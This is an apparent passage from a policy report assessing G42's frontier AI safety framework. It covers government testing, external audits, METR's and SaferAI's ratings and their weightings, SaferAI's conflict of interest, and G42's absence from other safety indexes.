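G42 has made public statements about cooperating with governments, but none about government testing. Its website says it actively collaborates with regulatory bodies, although the same page puts "external collaboration" in the third phase of the Framework's rollout, which began only in February 2026. In the Framework, G42 promises to engage with government agencies to help shape safety standards. Anthropic committed more specifically, in the policy METR quotes, to notify a US government body if a model needs stronger protections than its standard ones. No evidence has turned up that G42 has given model evaluations to the UAE government, or that a UAE agency has tested a G42 model.

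The United States has some leverage over G42 because the company needs American chips. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised exports of advanced Nvidia chips to G42, on condition that it met security and reporting requirements. Such conditions can give American officials information about G42's data centres and customers. They may also give officials access to its models or test results, but this is unconfirmed.

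A UAE government test would count as outside participation under paragraph VIII, but it would be less convincing as independent evidence because the state has ties to G42's leadership, and a critical finding could embarrass the people the testers ultimately answer to. A UAE agency could reduce this doubt by publishing its methods and results, or by inviting another country's institute to repeat the tests.

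Brundage and colleagues recommend that private auditors do most of the auditing while governments set the standards and supervise the auditors, partly to avoid concentrating power over AI oversight in a single institution. That reason is especially strong in Abu Dhabi, where the same people can hold senior posts in both G42 and the state.

G42's best defence is that outsiders may already have tested its models and audited its Framework in private. Paragraph VII allows this, and contracts with evaluators are often confidential. G42 could have shown test results to the UAE government, Microsoft or a hired security firm without any public record. It may also see little point in paying for an outside evaluation of models that are well behind the frontier.

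The defence is stronger for withholding results than for withholding the testers' names. G42 may have good reason to keep the results of a biology test private, but it could still name the organisation that ran the test and say what that organisation examined.

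## How have independent trackers rated G42?

G42 does well with the trackers that review its Framework, but no tracker appears to have rated whether it follows the Framework. METR records which companies have published a framework and what each one contains. SaferAI scores how good the commitments are. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) also assesses what companies do, but it doesn't cover G42.

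### Publication and contents

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an online index, lists G42 among the companies that published a framework after the Seoul summit, though METR warns that a listing is not an endorsement. Stelling and colleagues name six signatories that had still not published one, including Mistral AI and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute.

METR's comparison of twelve frameworks, in the version of December 2025, marks nine elements as present or absent. G42's Framework has all nine.

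| Element | G42 | Frameworks with this element, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Present | 9 |
| Security for model weights | Present | 11 |
| Deployment safeguards | Present | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | Present | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | Present | 8 |
| Drawing out a model's full capabilities in tests | Present | 7 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | Present | 9 |
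| Accountability | Present | 12 |
| Policy updates | Present | 12 |

The five other companies with all nine elements are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Amazon lacks one element, and Cohere has only four.

Nine "present" marks are a real achievement for a company outside the frontier, but "present" is a low bar. METR defines accountability as an intention to set up both internal and external oversight, and it credits all twelve companies with it. For G42, it quotes only a passage about the internal Governance Board and lists the company's promise of an annual external review under policy updates. The accountability mark therefore gives little information about outside oversight, and none of the nine marks depends on whether a review took place.

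### SaferAI's scores

Stelling and colleagues mark each framework on 65 criteria, from 0% if the framework does not mention the subject to 100% if it meets the highest possible standard. The marks in between are 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%. A firm "we will" earns more than "we may consider". They weight the criteria by importance and average them within four dimensions, each of which counts for a quarter of the total:

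- **Risk identification:** which dangers the company looks for, and how it thinks they could arise.
- **Risk analysis and evaluation:** how much risk it will accept, and which thresholds trigger action.
- **Risk treatment:** its safeguards, and how it will check that they work.
- **Risk governance:** who makes the decisions, who can challenge them and who audits the result.

| Dimension | G42 | G42's rank | Median | Highest |
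|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 17% | 6th | 16% | 32% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 18% | 6th | 17% | 28% |
| Risk treatment | 24% | 5th | 21% | 41% |
| Risk governance | 38% | 2nd | 20% | 49% |
| **Total** | **24%** | **3rd** | **18%** | **34%** |

Only Anthropic (34%) and OpenAI (33%) scored higher overall. Meta came fourth with 21% and Google DeepMind fifth with 20%. All the totals are low because the criteria come from industries with decades of practice in managing risk, and Stelling and colleagues call them aspirational. A company that matched the best of the twelve companies' commitments on each criterion would still score only 54%, according to the paper's results section (the abstract gives 51%).

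G42 ranked third because of its governance score. On the other three dimensions alone, it would average about 20% and rank fifth, behind OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. It scored 90% for having a management committee dedicated to risk, while ten of the other eleven companies scored 10% or less. It also scored 90% for letting employees report non-compliance anonymously, but 0% for oversight by its board of directors and 0% for naming an owner for each risk.

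The mark for the committee may be out of date because it is based on the Frontier AI Governance Board, whose duties G42 has since reassigned.

Outside governance, G42's best mark was 90% for its security levels, which clearly define the kind of attacker each should stop. It scored 25% for how well it describes its capability thresholds and 10% for quantifying them. It got 2% for assurance processes, meaning ways to show that a model with dangerous capabilities would not cause harm of its own accord.

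These numbers come from the current text of the study, which mentions Anthropic's February 2026 policy change but does not score it. SaferAI published ratings on the same number of criteria in July 2025. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported then that AI companies, including Anthropic, were far from having strong practices. No separate G42 score from that round has been found. G42 does not seem to have revised its Framework since, so the study's marks should still apply to the current document.

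### The marks for outside scrutiny

Much of the total score has nothing to do with outsiders, so the useful marks for paragraphs VII and VIII are those on audit, independent evaluation and transparency.

| What the framework should commit to | G42 | Highest of the twelve |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews by external auditors | 90% | 90% |
| Outsiders vetting the methods of capability evaluations | 25% | 25% |
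| Outsiders running or repeating capability evaluations | 0% | 50% |
| Outsiders verifying safeguards against misuse | 25% | 25% |
| Outsiders verifying security measures | 10% | 25% |
| Sharing evaluation results with the public and authorities | 25% | 90% |
| Letting outside evaluators write their reports independently | 0% | 0% |
| Telling the public what the risks are | 50% | 75% |
| Explaining the governance structure | 75% | 90% |
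| Sharing information with other companies and governments | 90% | 90% |

G42 scored highest for external audit but got no credit for external model evaluation, because it promised yearly outside checks of its conduct but not outside testing of its models. Anthropic got 50% for external model evaluation, and OpenAI and Amazon got 25% each. Stelling and colleagues say that even Anthropic and OpenAI left the use of outside evaluators to their own discretion.

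G42's 90% mark for audits depends on the wording of its commitment. Stelling and colleagues quote a commitment to "annual external audits to verify compliance with the Framework", while METR quotes a passage about reviewing the Framework's adequacy. The document may contain both. If G42 committed only to a review of adequacy, 90% looks generous.

G42's 90% for sharing information is also based partly on a promise directly relevant to paragraph VII. G42 says in the Framework that it will give the UAE government "more detailed information", but it has not reported doing so. G42 scored only 25% for sharing evaluation results, which the study lists as one of G42's weaknesses.

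The weights make the total a poor guide to paragraph VIII. The criterion on external auditors is half of the audit section, which is a fifth of governance, which is a quarter of the total:

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 2.5% of the total

G42 scored 90% on this promise, which gives it about 2.25 of its 24 points. If the raters withheld those points until G42 published a review, its total would fall to about 22, still just ahead of Meta. G42 promised nothing about outsiders running or repeating evaluations, but that criterion is worth only 0.75 points.

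### Can SaferAI fairly score a framework it helped to write?

SaferAI advised G42 on the Framework, and Stelling and colleagues disclose this next to the results. This relationship may have made them lenient. Two other researchers reviewed every score, but the whole team worked at SaferAI.

G42 could have gained from the relationship even if every mark was fair. The criteria come from a risk management framework by Campos and colleagues, and three of its authors also worked on the scoring. People from the same organisation thus advised on G42's text, helped to design the criteria and did the scoring. A company advised by its future examiner will probably write what that examiner wants to read. The study also lists as a strength that G42 named the outside collaborators who helped refine its risk areas, and these may well include SaferAI.

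Still, the marks don't look biased in G42's favour. G42 got zero on many criteria, and a sceptical reader can check the published reasoning against the Framework. The Framework's strengths are also fairly easy to verify, since a reader can see, for example, whether the text sets up a risk committee.

The conflict of interest casts more doubt on G42's rank than on the broad assessment of its Framework. G42 is three points ahead of Meta. Raising the score on a criterion weighted as heavily as external audit from 25% to 50% adds about 0.6 points, so five generous decisions of that size would account for the lead. It would take far more to make a bad framework score like a good one. It seems safe to say that G42's Framework is above average on governance and near the middle on the rest, but its third place should carry little weight until raters with no link to G42 repeat the exercise.

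G42 does not appear to have replied publicly to its scores.

### Why the trackers disagree

METR marks every element as present for G42, while SaferAI gives the company 24%. These ratings are compatible because METR checks whether an element is there and SaferAI rates how much the company commits itself to. For example, METR marks G42's conditions for halting development as present, while Stelling and colleagues give its pause policy 25%. METR also marks how often G42 will run evaluations as present, and Stelling and colleagues give that 50%.

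The evidence a tracker counts can matter just as much. Stelling and colleagues score Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%, but they report that AI Lab Watch, another scorecard, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. They explain that they read only the frameworks, while other assessments also count things like safety research and model cards.

SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, covered all public documents. It later narrowed the scope, partly because companies publish very different amounts, which could favour larger ones. That choice is reasonable, but it particularly benefits G42, which has a detailed framework but no published results in biology or cybersecurity. A tracker that also counted results would probably rank G42 lower.

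No dated verdict on G42 has turned up from AI Lab Watch or from the Seoul Tracker, which follows the summit commitments.

### The indexes that leave G42 out

The Future of Life Institute did not grade G42 in its summer or winter 2025 safety index. The *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) graded seven companies, and the winter edition graded eight: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Z.ai, xAI, Meta, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. The omission is understandable, since the index covers leading developers and G42 has no known frontier model.

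The index grades safety frameworks, risk assessment and information sharing separately, which can help separate a company's promises from its conduct, but it does not grade G42. In the summer edition, xAI got a D+ for its framework, an F for risk assessment and a C+ for information sharing. Similar grades for G42 would show whether the company, whose framework is well regarded, had also tested its models and published the results.

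No G42 entry has turned up in the Foundation Model Transparency Index either. The index scores developers on how much they disclose about their models, so an entry could have shown how G42's disclosures about Jais compare with other developers'.

### Is it worth scoring a document?

Stelling and colleagues largely accept the objection that these ratings reward good writing. They note that a company could satisfy even their audit criterion while hiring auditors who lack expertise or independence. They also cite a broken promise by xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without a model card although it had committed to share evaluation results.

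The objection is especially strong for G42. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the leading five developers. Stelling and colleagues suggest that such companies may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out. G42 scored 90% on the criterion for annual audits, above Anthropic's 75%, but it has not published any outside review. METR has reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk.

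A written promise gives outsiders something to check. When xAI replaced "would" with "may" in its framework and dropped its commitment to external testing of safeguards, Stelling and colleagues could compare the two versions and lower xAI's scores. They could do the same to G42 if it removed the annual review from its next version. Anyone can say a review is overdue only because G42 set a yearly schedule.

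This works only for precise promises, which excludes G42's discretionary promise to seek expert advice. It also works better when breaking a promise has consequences. California's Senate Bill 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large frontier developer violates its own framework, but the Seoul commitments have no such penalty.
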